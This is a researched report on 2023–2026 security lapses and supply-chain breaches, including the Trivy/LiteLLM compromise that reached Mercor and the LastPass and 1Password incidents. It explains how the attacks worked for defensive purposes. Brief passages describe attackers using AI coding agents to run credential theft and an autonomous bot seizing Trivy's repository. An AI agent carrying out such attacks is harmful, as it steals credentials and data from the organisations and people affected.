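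The missing second factor and the test application's excessive privileges both look like basic security lapses, and the attack depended on both. The hackers could not have logged in with the guessed password alone if the account had required a second factor. With fewer privileges on the application, they could not have moved beyond the test systems. In its guidance for other security teams, Microsoft wrote that its current rules would require a second factor if the same team set up the account today. It also advised those teams to look closely at the privileges of accounts no longer in use.

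### A contractor's repository and a former employee's account

The American cybersecurity agency CISA advises other organisations on protecting their credentials. In 2026 it learned that a contractor had put some of CISA's own credentials on the public internet. The contractor had copied the agency's files for building cloud systems to a public repository in a personal account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

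KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the files included administrator keys for three servers in Amazon's government cloud and unencrypted passwords for dozens of internal systems. They had been public for almost six months when GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed credentials, found them on May 14. In eSecurity Planet's *CISA GitHub Leak Exposes AWS GovCloud Secrets*, a GitGuardian researcher noted that the repository contained commands to turn off GitHub's own feature for detecting credentials.

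CISA reviewed the incident and found that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments and that no mission data had leaked. The missing precautions were known and feasible, but their absence did not cause a break-in, so the leak was a near miss rather than a hygiene failure in the strict sense. CISA was lucky, because the most important keys kept working for more than two days after KrebsOnSecurity alerted the agency.

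When an engineer left CrowdSec, a French security company, in May 2026, it closed most of his accounts but kept his GitHub access open so that he could finish some work. His laptop had picked up malicious software from TanStack, a set of programming components that attackers had tampered with on May 11. On May 22 someone used a token from his account to copy about 170 private repositories. CrowdSec closed the account three days later without noticing the copying, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026).

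The company learned of the theft only in September, when the code appeared on an online forum. CrowdSec (2026) first announced that no names or client data had leaked, but corrected this a day later because the repositories contained the email addresses of 83 users and details of 51 potential investors. CrowdSec found no changes to its code and no access to its databases.

Closing a departing employee's accounts is a routine precaution, and CrowdSec had closed the engineer's other accounts. If it had also closed his GitHub account when he left, the copying on May 22 would have failed, so this was a hygiene failure. But that was only part of the cause, because the attackers obtained the token through a supply-chain attack that also reached two employees' devices at OpenAI, and they might have copied the repositories while the engineer still worked at CrowdSec.

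### Why do experts make these mistakes?

Security experts usually blame ordinary lapses on a few conditions inside large organisations. These cases provide good evidence for some of those explanations but little for others.

The evidence is clearest for neglected test systems. At Microsoft, hackers reached executives' email through an old test account and an old test application. Nobody does important work on a test system, so few people notice if a new security rule isn't applied to it. It can also keep privileges it was given when somebody still needed it.

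There is also good evidence that organisations put off precautions because they are disruptive. Microsoft understandably stopped rotating its signing keys after an outage, but this left a seven-year-old key in use. After the test-account breach, it promised to apply its current standards to old systems even where this would disrupt its business, so it had presumably been avoiding such disruption. CISA's rotation was slow because its systems have many connections with those of federal and industry partners. GitGuardian recommends practising a rotation before an incident makes it urgent. The company sells tools for finding exposed credentials, but CISA drew much the same lesson.

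Unclear ownership may explain Cloudflare's error, though this is an inference, because Cloudflare doesn't say who was responsible for the four credentials. If each service account had had a named owner, staff could have asked that person whether the account was in use. At CISA, unclear responsibility prolonged the leak but didn't cause it. A GitGuardian researcher emailed the contractor, tried a reporting system meant for flaws in other organisations' products and finally turned to a journalist. Nine automated warnings from GitGuardian had also gone unanswered. The researcher blamed CISA for ignoring them, but GitGuardian normally sends such warnings to the account that exposed the data, so they may have reached only the contractor.

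The evidence on incentives comes mainly from the Board's study of Microsoft. The Board criticised "a corporate culture that deprioritized enterprise security investments". Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, described Microsoft's decisions to give security a lower priority as a root cause in *Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Board also suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider putting off new features until security had improved substantially. This is fairly strong evidence about one company, since the Board could question Microsoft and compare it with competitors. None of the other cases shows whether managers rewarded features over security.

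The evidence that acquisitions contribute to such lapses is weaker. The Board faulted Microsoft for letting an employee of a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network in 2021. Microsoft suspected a link to the later theft of the key, but nobody has shown one.

None of these cases shows that lapses happen because administrators get exceptions from rules that everyone else has to follow, though that may well be true in general. CrowdSec made an exception for a departing engineer, and the CISA contractor uploaded files publicly, which other CISA users could also do. CrowdSec's case better supports the broader point that informal exceptions need to be controlled, whoever gets them. In TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026), the security consultant Jen Waltz accepted that such exceptions often have a good business reason,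 but recommended giving each one an owner and an automatic end date.

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that made the mistakes. They may be candid about a lapse they have fixed, such as a forgotten account, but prefer not to discuss staffing or budgets. That may make individual errors look more important than they are.

Expertise gives limited protection against these problems. It helps people choose the right precautions, but a large organisation also has to apply each one to thousands of accounts, machines and contractors, and keep doing so as people leave and systems change.

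### AI and the search for lapses

A lapse does no harm until an attacker finds it, so organisations have often had time to correct their mistakes. Automated attacks are reducing that time, and AI probably makes such attacks easier to build and run.

In November 2026 an attacker stole more than 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days (Fadilpašić, 2026, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*). The figures come from *React2Keys*, an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, which linked the servers to more than 400 organisations. The attacker looked for servers with React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites use. The flaw had been public for about a year and a fix was available, so each victim that had not installed it suffered a hygiene failure. The attacker also checked the stolen credentials and stockpiled the valuable ones (Arghire,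 2026, *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*).

The campaign was fast as well as large. According to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026), the attacker checked public records of new website certificates every three minutes and could test a new server within minutes of its going online. On some servers, the attacker left a key that still gave it access after the owner fixed the flaw.

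It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the campaign, which CloudSEK calls "AI-powered". Ordinary software can check a public list every three minutes. Cybersecurity Dive described another campaign that exploited the same flaw and ran automatically once it had identified a target, and Cisco's researchers counted at least 766 affected servers in it. The November campaign was about 25 times as large, but AI is only one possible reason. CloudSEK's investigators got into the attacker's systems and recovered its records, so they may have been able to count more of the victims.

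AI's role is clearer in an operation from earlier in the year. The DFIR Report's *bissa scanner exposed ai assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) examined a server that an attacker had left exposed. Its files showed that the attacker used two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, in daily work to help fix problems, coordinate tasks and improve the system that collected stolen data. This suggests that AI lets one person run an operation that would otherwise need more people or more skill.

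A simple model with invented figures shows how faster searching raises the risk from a lapse. Suppose that attackers find any given lapse about once a year on average, at random times. If the lapse lasts 30 days, the chance that they find it before the organisation corrects it is 1 − e^(−30/365), or about 8%. If they search ten times as fast, the chance rises to 56%. For an organisation with five such lapses, the chance that attackers find at least one rises from 34% to 98%. The risk depends on the search rate multiplied by the time the lapse lasts, so an organisation facing a search ten times as fast has to correct its lapses in three days instead of 30 to keep the risk the same.

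Defenders can also search for lapses, as GitGuardian did when it found CISA's files, but finding one first helps only if somebody acts on it. Leaving nine warnings unanswered and taking two days to rotate credentials would matter much more against an attacker who tests new targets every few minutes.

### Would the attackers have got in anyway?

Blaming a break-in on poor "hygiene" can be unfair to the victim. After a break-in, investigators know the attacker's path and can easily find a missing precaution along it. Before the break-in, that precaution was one of thousands, and the staff may have had good reasons to work on others first.

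The definition partly answers this objection, because investigators can use evidence from before the break-in to judge what was known and feasible. Cloudflare had already planned its rotation, and Microsoft had retired signing keys in the past but then stopped doing so. The evidence is weaker for Okta, which did not say whether, before the intrusion, it had considered blocking personal browser profiles.

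The rotation arithmetic strengthens the objection, though. A company that can take any one precaution may still be unable to take all of them without error. At 99.9% reliability it will have a few gaps, and if an attacker uses one, investigators will correctly call it preventable. A single hygiene failure is therefore weak evidence that an organisation is careless. The Board had better grounds for criticising Microsoft because it found "a cascade of avoidable errors" (quoted in Uren, 2024).

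Closing a lapse might also not have stopped a state attacker, because an intelligence service that finds one way in closed may look for another. Closing the lapse would then only have made the attack harder. How likely this is depends on how much the attacker wanted that particular victim and what other ways in were available.

| Case | Likely attacker | Probable effect of closing the lapse |
|---|---|---|
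| Okta | Not named by Okta | Stopped this attack, if Okta is right about the saved password |
| Cloudflare | Probably a state | Stopped this attack, with a later attempt likely |
| Microsoft signing key | Group linked to China | Raised the cost |
| Microsoft test account | Russian intelligence | Raised the cost |
| CrowdSec | Unknown | Probably stopped the copying |
| Servers in the November 2026 campaign | Someone attacking at random | Stopped the attack on that server |

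Correcting the lapse helps most against someone attacking at random, who has thousands of other targets and little reason to spend time on a server that has the fix.

The Cloudflare breach is the best evidence that closing a lapse can also stop a capable attacker, at least for a while. Prince and colleagues believed that a state was responsible and wanted lasting access to Cloudflare's global network. Yet the attacker failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and customer dashboard, and later attempts on many other systems also failed. Only the unrotated credentials worked. Without them, the attacker would probably have left with nothing in November 2023, though a state with that aim could have returned with a different method.

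It is less clear that fixing the lapses at Microsoft would have stopped the attacks. Midnight Blizzard has used stolen credentials, supply-chain attacks and the access of companies that provide services to its targets. It had a strong motive to learn what Microsoft knew about it, so a second factor on one test account might only have delayed it. The theft of the signing key remains unexplained, and thieves who could take a key from 2016 might have been able to take the current one. Regular rotation would still have forced them to steal each new key, giving Microsoft more chances to catch them.

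Making attacks harder is worthwhile even if a determined state eventually gets in. Guessing passwords takes an intelligence service very little effort, so it can try this on many organisations. Tampering with a supplier's updates, as at SolarWinds, takes months of work, so the service can attempt far fewer of these attacks.

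## How a compromised vulnerability scanner reached the AI companies' suppliers

Tampering with suppliers took much less work in the spring of 2026 than it had at SolarWinds. A criminal group calling itself TeamPCP stole credentials from users of Trivy, a free security scanner, and used some of those credentials to tamper with other companies' software. The altered software then stole credentials from its own users. By early April the victims included Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

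Mercor was exposed to Trivy through a program it used called LiteLLM, whose developers used Trivy. This is an example of inherited trust. If company A runs B's software and B runs C's, a lapse at C exposes A, even though A never chose C and may not know it exists.

Most companies inherit far more suppliers than they choose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company installs 50 programs, each built from 20 components by other makers, and that each program or component has a 0.1% chance per year of being tampered with. The chance that at least one is tampered with in a year is about 5% for the 50 programs alone, but about 65% once their 1,000 components are included. The 65% overstates the danger, because programs often share components and because a company is unharmed if tampered code is removed before the company installs it. Still, choosing the 50 programs carefully does little to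 reduce the risk from their components.

### Trivy's stolen token

Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner. Many companies run it in their build pipelines before they publish new software.

Trivy's developers keep its code on GitHub, which can run automated jobs, such as tests, whenever somebody proposes a change. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, so these jobs should not have access to powerful credentials, but one of Trivy's did. In late February 2026, attackers exploited this misconfiguration to steal a privileged token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The token belonged to a service account, and BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) found that at least 33 automated jobs across Aqua's projects used it.

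It is unclear who stole the token. StepSecurity (2026) blamed an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, which took over Trivy's repository on February 28, made it private and deleted many past releases. BoostSecurity thinks that somebody else probably stole the token a day earlier and that the bot then tested it.

Aqua disclosed the break-in on March 1 and rotated its credentials, but later acknowledged that the attackers had kept some working credentials. The Trivy maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), suggests how they may have done so. The rotation took a few days, and the team did not cancel all the old credentials at the same time. An attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to copy the new credentials as the team created them.

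A team that replaces its credentials gradually can therefore fail even if, unlike Cloudflare, it overlooks none of them. Docker runs Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, and its *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) recommends cancelling every credential before issuing any replacements. Automated jobs that need the credentials stop working in the meantime, but the thief is left with no working credentials.

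On March 19 the attackers used their remaining access to start Trivy's release process, which published a malicious version, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for trivy-action and all seven for setup-trivy, two add-ons that run Trivy inside GitHub's automation. The malicious code collected credentials from the machine it ran on and sent them to the attackers. The real scan still ran and gave the expected results, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

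The malicious release was available for about three hours, and the redirected trivy-action labels for about 12 hours. On March 22 the attackers returned, put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub using credentials they had stolen separately, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua found no sign that the attackers had reached its commercial product, which it builds in a separate system.

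### Version labels and pinning

A pipeline might fetch version 0.34.2 of trivy-action before each scan. On GitHub, such a version number is usually a tag, a label that points to a commit (a saved state of the project's code). Anyone with enough access to the repository can move the tag to another commit, and the pipeline will then fetch that commit's code instead. On March 19, a pipeline could therefore have fetched safe code in the morning and malicious code in the evening under the same version number.

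The companies running these pipelines had not changed anything, so they had no update to review. The attackers had also copied the original authors' names, dates and descriptions onto the replacement commits. A careful reader could have noticed that code supposedly from 2021 was built on code from March 2026, but pipelines don't normally check for this.

The attackers left only the newest version's trivy-action label unchanged. The maintainers credit a GitHub feature they had turned on in early March, which locks published releases. Aqua also suggests in its post that the attackers avoided this label because moving it might have drawn attention.

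Pinning means telling the pipeline to fetch a particular commit instead of a tag. Each commit has an identifier calculated from its contents. Any change to the code produces a different identifier, so an attacker cannot put new code behind an identifier that a pipeline already uses.

However, pinning a component does not pin everything that the component fetches. Some companies had taken the recommended precaution of pinning trivy-action to a specific commit, and had chosen one from before April 9, 2025. They got a safe copy of trivy-action, but that copy used a movable tag to fetch setup-trivy, which was malicious for about four hours.

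Pinning also doesn't show whether the code was safe in the first place. As Docker pointed out, pinning guarantees that a customer gets the same file every time, but not that a trusted party built it. A pinned tool also receives no security fixes until somebody updates the pin, which matters because attackers now exploit new flaws quickly.

### How LiteLLM's scanner exposed its publishing key

LiteLLM lets programs send requests to many AI models in a common format. A company with a customer-service chatbot can use it to switch from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one without rewriting much code. Programmers usually install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python software.

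LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses that allowed the malicious version of Trivy to lead to a malicious version of LiteLLM. The pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. Every step, including the Trivy scan, could therefore read those credentials, although a scanner has no use for them.

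Correcting any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attack from spreading. Pinning Trivy would have kept it on a safe version. If Trivy had run in its own environment, even a malicious version would have had no access to publishing credentials. Short-lived credentials, which PyPI also supports, would probably have expired before the attackers could use them.

It is debatable whether leaving the scanner unpinned was a hygiene failure, because security experts recommended pinning but many developers didn't do it. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relayed Daniel Hnyk's analysis of 2,337 software packages that depended on LiteLLM, which found that 88% allowed the malicious versions. Some developers deliberately leave versions open so that their package works alongside others, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness alone.

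On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that these versions searched for passwords, keys and cloud credentials. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker package were unaffected because the company had pinned the components inside it, a precaution it had not taken in the pipeline that checked the product. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's users were attacked again in October, after the company failed to cancel a different key that it had exposed in May.

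### How long, and how many victims?

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the malicious versions of LiteLLM to March 27, but LiteLLM's notice gives the exact time they appeared on March 24. The later date may come from a mix-up with Telnyx, another package the same group tampered with, since *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) dates the disclosure of that attack to March 27.

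Sources also disagree about how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and Hnyk's analysis used 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI is probably right, since it hosted the versions and received its first complaint only after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hnyk, relayed by Willison | Downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 46 minutes | 46,996 |
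| PyPI | Downloads of those versions during the attack | More than 119,000 |
| Mandiant, relayed by Hartman | Online business software environments compromised in the wider campaign | More than 1,000 |
| CloudSEK | Organisations with stolen credentials | More than 2,500 |
| CloudSEK | Build pipelines compromised | 434,000 |

The two download counts work out at roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so most of the difference between them comes from the length of time each covers. PyPI compared its own rate with LiteLLM's usual 1,700 or so installations a minute and concluded that 40% to 50% of installations simply took the latest version.

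Download counts don't reliably show how many victims there were, because one company's pipelines may install the same program many times a day. CloudSEK's figures appeared in August. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the 2,500 organisations had credentials stolen. The text of *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) is more cautious, stating that the malicious releases "may have exposed" credentials. The 434,000 pipelines are hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads. Some pipelines may have used stored copies, or the data may include credentials stolen elsewhere in the campaign.

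TechRadar reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found stolen keys that still worked almost five months after the attack, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had rotated them.

PyPI recommends a "cooldown", which means waiting until a version is, say, three days old before installing it. That would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that lets those through. If everyone waited, there would be no early victims to discover malicious versions, so the method depends on researchers who examine new software before others install it. A cooldown might not have helped against the redirected Trivy labels, because they looked like old versions.

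### Mercor and its customers

Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a security breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. Mercor also said that it had contained the incident and that outside investigators were at work, but it did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about what the attackers claimed to have taken.

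Those claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to include workplace messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that it had some genuine data, but they don't establish how much, and extortionists have reason to exaggerate. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Researchers at the security company Wiz said that TeamPCP had begun working with the gang, so TeamPCP may have passed on credentials.

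The Next Web reports that the four terabytes consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The article attributes the total to Mercor's findings, but the breakdown to court filings and the hackers' own claims. A class action filed against Mercor on April 1 alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

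Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and made no public comment. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) and The Next Web report that OpenAI investigated the breach but continued its projects with Mercor. Google was reportedly also assessing the breach. The Next Web mentions an investigation at Anthropic but reports that the company had not publicly commented on its exposure.

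AI companies had reason to worry about more than personal data, because the instructions a company gives when it orders training data can reveal which skills it is trying to improve and how it judges a good answer. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, described a possible leak of several companies' criteria for selecting data, rules for labelling it and training strategies. As of early April, none of the companies had publicly confirmed such a leak. Meta's pause suggests that it took the possibility seriously, though it might also have paused only until it knew that the supplier was secure.

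### Other victims of the campaign

The evidence that attackers breached Cisco, which makes network equipment, is weaker than some reports imply. Hartman called Cisco a confirmed victim and wrote that attackers had used credentials stolen through Trivy to copy more than 300 private repositories, including code for AI products and code belonging to banks and US government agencies. But according to SC Media's *Trivy supply chain intrusion reportedly compromises Cisco source code*, the account came from BleepingComputer, a security news site, which relied on an unnamed source. By April 8 Cisco had made no public statement about the attackers' extortion claim.

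Checkmarx, another security company, believes that attackers probably entered its GitHub repositories through the Trivy compromise on March 19 (Checkmarx, 2026). Four days later, the attackers published malicious versions of some of its tools, including an add-on for KICS, a scanner that checks the configuration of cloud systems. (Aqua's post mistakenly calls KICS an Aqua product.) The attackers copied data from Checkmarx's repositories on March 30, and Lapsus$ published it on April 25.

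Checkmarx had rotated the credentials it thought were exposed but, like Aqua, it did not shut the attackers out. On April 22 they used stored credentials to publish more malicious tools, and on May 9 they used access from the March break-in to tamper with another tool. SecurityWeek reported that the April attack on Checkmarx led to a compromise of the command-line version of Bitwarden, a password manager.

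The malicious Bitwarden tool was available for about an hour and a half. Bitwarden (2026) found no evidence that the attackers had accessed the passwords its customers store. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* (2026) initially found nothing to connect the April attacks with TeamPCP's March campaign. Checkmarx later traced the attack on its own tools to that campaign, and Microsoft (2026) also treated both attacks as an expansion of it. A lapse at Aqua could thus affect a Bitwarden user through two other companies' software.

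TeamPCP also claimed an attack on GitHub in May. An employee's computer ran a malicious code editor extension, and the attackers used credentials from that computer to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories (Sophos, *GitHub internal repositories breached*, 2026). GitHub found no effect on customers' repositories. No public evidence connects this break-in to the credentials stolen through Trivy.

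### Why a scanner was a good place to start

Trivy was valuable to the attackers because of where it ran. LiteLLM's developers, for example, had put it in the same environment as the keys for publishing their software. Sophos similarly said that the Checkmarx scanner and Bitwarden's tool run with high privileges, near many credentials, and may receive little scrutiny.

Any program with the same access would have worked. LiteLLM and the editor extension that let attackers into GitHub are not security tools. But security tools are especially likely to have that access, because companies want to scan software just before they publish it, and the publishing pipeline needs the keys.

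The attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious code, which a scanner that looks for known flaws would not be expected to flag. Docker explained that they had not exploited a bug in Trivy's code, although TechRadar wrote that they had targeted a known vulnerability in it. Running Trivy separately from the publishing keys would still have protected LiteLLM, whose developers began separating the two after the attack.

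None of these accounts reports a theft of model weights. That is weak evidence that AI companies protect their weights well, because a supplier like Mercor can produce training data without holding a copy of the model. But it needs to know what its customers want their models to learn, so attackers who never entered an AI company's network may still have obtained some of its training methods.

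## What decides whether a breach reaches the protected asset

Most organisations cannot keep every intruder out of every system, so they also try to limit how far an intruder can get. Containment means designing systems so that compromising one part of an organisation does not give an intruder the asset, which is whatever the organisation most needs to protect. A password manager's main asset is its customers' stored passwords, and an AI developer's assets include its model weights.

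The two main ways to contain a break-in are separation and cryptographic protection. Separation puts the asset behind different accounts, networks and build pipelines from everything else, so a credential stolen in one place doesn't work in another. For example, a hotel might run its guest wifi and its payment system on different networks. With cryptographic protection, the company stores the asset only in encrypted form and does not have the key. A messaging service that encrypts messages on the sender's phone cannot read them, and neither can somebody who breaks into its servers.

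A company's own administrators can usually get past separation, so an intruder who takes over the right administrator's account can too. Cryptographic protection doesn't have this weakness, but it suits only data that the company never has to read. The password managers LastPass and 1Password rely on both separation and cryptographic protection, and intruders got far into both companies' systems.

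### How an intruder collected LastPass's keys

LastPass customers keep their passwords in a vault, which their own devices encrypt with a key made from a master password. LastPass never receives the master password, so it cannot open the vaults. In 2022 it kept backups of its customer database, including the encrypted vaults, in Amazon's cloud, and it also encrypted these backups with its own key.

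To read a LastPass backup, an intruder needed three secrets: an access key for Amazon's storage, the encrypted backup key, and a third key to decrypt the backup key. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes the theft of all three. In August 2022 someone compromised a software developer's laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. The copied repositories contained the encrypted backup key.

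On August 12 someone, possibly a different person, broke into a senior engineer's home computer through an outdated version of Plex, a media program. The intruder installed software that recorded the engineer's typing, including the master password, and got past the second login factor with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted. The engineer's work vault contained the other two secrets.

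LastPass did have some separation. Remote employees could reach its internal network only from a company laptop, and only four employees had the key that unlocked the backup key. But employees could open their work vaults from personal devices over the internet, and they commonly linked their work and personal vaults, which let one master password open both. The regulator fined LastPass £1.2 million over these two practices.

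This arrangement was much weaker than keeping the three secrets in separate places. Suppose, to invent a figure, that an intruder has a 10% chance of getting into any one place where LastPass kept a secret. If each secret were in a different place, the chance of getting all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But one engineer's vault held two of them. If the other three engineers' vaults held the same two, the chance of opening at least one vault would be 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, and the chance of getting all three secrets would be 0.1 × 0.34, or 3.4%.

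Even the 3.4% figure is based on the assumption that one break-in doesn't make the next one easier. At LastPass, it did. The company said the intruder used information from the first incident to explore and copy its cloud storage (Security Affairs, *LastPass discloses second attack*).

LastPass rotated its Amazon access keys between August 16 and 18, after discovering the first incident. It didn't yet know that the engineer's computer had been compromised, and on August 20 the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's vault. By September 22 the intruder had copied the backups.

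### Guessing the master passwords

The intruder could now read customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. The intruder could also read the addresses of the websites saved in their vaults, because LastPass had not encrypted those addresses separately. The saved usernames, passwords and notes were still encrypted, and to read them the intruder had to guess each customer's master password.

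Someone guessing the password to a stolen copy can't be locked out after a few wrong guesses, as they could be on a website, so the only limit is the work that each guess takes. LastPass made guessing slower by repeating the calculation that turns a master password into a key. The default was 100,100 repetitions, or iterations, but older accounts often had fewer. *LastPass breach update* (2023), a critical analysis of the company's statements, describes a test account still set to 5,000 and other accounts set to 1. LastPass had also required longer master passwords since 2018, but only for new accounts.

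The table shows how long an attacker would need to try every possibility, assuming computers that perform a trillion iterations a second, an invented figure.

| Master password | 100,100 iterations | 5,000 iterations | 1 iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the billion most common passwords | 100 seconds | 5 seconds | Almost no time |
| Eight random lowercase letters and digits | 3.3 days | 4 hours | 3 seconds |
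| Twelve random lowercase letters and digits | 15,000 years | 750 years | 55 days |

LastPass told customers that guessing their master password would take "millions of years" if they had followed its default settings. That may be true of a long random password, but people rarely choose one. The unencrypted website addresses also helped the attackers choose which vaults to focus on, since a vault with a login for a cryptocurrency exchange is worth more guesses than one without. Changing the master password after the theft didn't help, because the stolen copy still opened with the old one, so customers had to change every password in the vault.

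Some business customers were exposed even if attackers guessed no passwords. Their employees logged in through the employer's own login service, and LastPass made each vault's key from two hidden parts. *LastPass breach update* cites an analysis by Chaim Sanders, who found that the stolen backups contained one part and that the other was identical for everyone at the same employer. An attacker who compromised any one employee could therefore open every vault at that company.

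Circumstantial evidence suggests that thieves opened some vaults. KrebsOnSecurity reported in September 2023 that some experts blamed the breach for a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts from security-conscious people in the technology industry. According to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT found that hackers took $12.38 million from LastPass users on two days in December 2024. Attackers would guess passwords on their own computers and leave no trace at LastPass, so it means little that the British regulator saw no evidence of anyone reading a vault's contents.

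### Malicious code on 1Password's servers

1Password also encrypts vaults on its customers' devices, but it makes the key from both the account password and the Secret Key, a random code that the customer's device creates when the account is set up. The company says it never keeps a copy of either (Hanson, 2026, *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack*).

The Secret Key has 128 random bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. An attacker who had stolen a vault and knew the account password would still need about ten billion billion years to try them all at a trillion guesses a second. A weak account password is therefore much less dangerous than a weak master password was at LastPass, as long as the attacker has only what is on the servers. Malware on a customer's laptop could still steal the Secret Key, because the laptop stores it.

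The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026) reports that an intruder took over a 1Password employee's GitHub account in November 2026. The intruder copied private source code, gained access to the build pipeline and added malicious code to the backend services, which run on 1Password's servers. That code downloaded the names, email addresses and account details of some customers.

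It also took tokens from some of the links 1Password emails to people joining or recovering an account. The tokens worked only with a login through the customer's employer or a six-digit code sent by email. 1Password has since changed the code to ten letters and digits, which raises the number of possible codes from a million to more than a trillion, according to TechSpot's *1Password confirms data breach after hacker compromises employee's GitHub account* (2026). The company saw no sign that anyone had used the tokens to take over an account.

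1Password says the intruder never had access to the contents of customers' vaults. Its design strongly supports part of this claim, because a vault copied from the servers would have been unreadable. The design doesn't prove that nobody copied any vaults, so outsiders depend on the company's investigation for that. As of late November, 1Password had not disclosed how the intruder got into the GitHub account, how long the malicious code ran or how many customers it affected.

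Malicious code in a released app would have been far worse, because encryption would not have protected customers' passwords. The app has to decrypt a vault to show customers their passwords, so a tampered version could wait until a customer unlocked the vault, then send its contents to the attacker along with the account password and Secret Key.

This was a realistic danger, since the intruder had entered the system that 1Password uses to build and release its software. Earlier in the year, attackers had published a tampered version of a tool from the rival Bitwarden. 1Password says that its apps and browser extensions were untouched. If they were, it was because separation kept the intruder out of them, 1Password intervened in time, or the intruder didn't try, and not because of cryptography.

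Software around the vault can also have flaws. 1Password acknowledged in a security advisory that its browser extension accepted unlock requests from some web addresses whose pages came from outside marketing platforms. An attacker would have needed to compromise one of those platforms first, and the flaw did not affect the encryption.

### Aqua's separate product

Separation alone may have protected Aqua Security's commercial product when attackers tampered with Trivy, its free scanner. As far as Aqua could tell, the attackers never reached the commercial product, which Aqua builds in a separate system. If both products had shared a pipeline and its credentials, Aqua's paying customers might have received malicious code too.

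Aqua was less successful at separating its other systems. The stolen service account token worked across several of its projects, and an intruder can cross a barrier by using an account that works on both sides of it.

It is also unclear how hard the attackers tried to reach the commercial product. They wanted credentials from as many pipelines as possible, and the free scanner already ran in a great many. Aqua's separation helped limit the damage, but the attackers may never have tried to get past it, so the breach is weak evidence of how well it would stop someone who wanted to reach the commercial product.

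### Stolen sales records and source code

Many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce, an online service for sales and support teams, and connect other programs to it. Each connected program has an OAuth token, a credential that lets it read the records without a password. Anyone who steals the token can usually read the records too.

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a website chat program owned by Salesloft, to copy Salesforce records. Google's investigators estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Several security companies were among these organisations, including Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. The tokens gave no access to the products these companies sell, because the sales team's chat program isn't connected to those products.

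The records still contained secrets because customers asking for technical support often paste in settings, logs or even passwords. The attackers searched the stolen text for credentials. Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own service in the stolen data and replaced them, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Okta avoided the theft because it accepted its Drift token only from approved internet addresses. Okta's customers had lacked similar protection in 2023, when stolen session tokens worked from any network.

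LastPass suffered a similar theft in 2026. According to ThaiCERT's *LastPass Confirms Customer CRM Data Exposure Following Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a group called Icarus broke into Klue, a service companies use to track competitors, and stole its customers' OAuth tokens. The group used LastPass's token to copy names, contact details, support cases and sales records from Salesforce. LastPass said the theft did not affect its production systems or customers' vaults. Four years earlier, an intruder had copied the vaults by compromising one engineer. The important difference between the two breaches was what each stolen credential could open.

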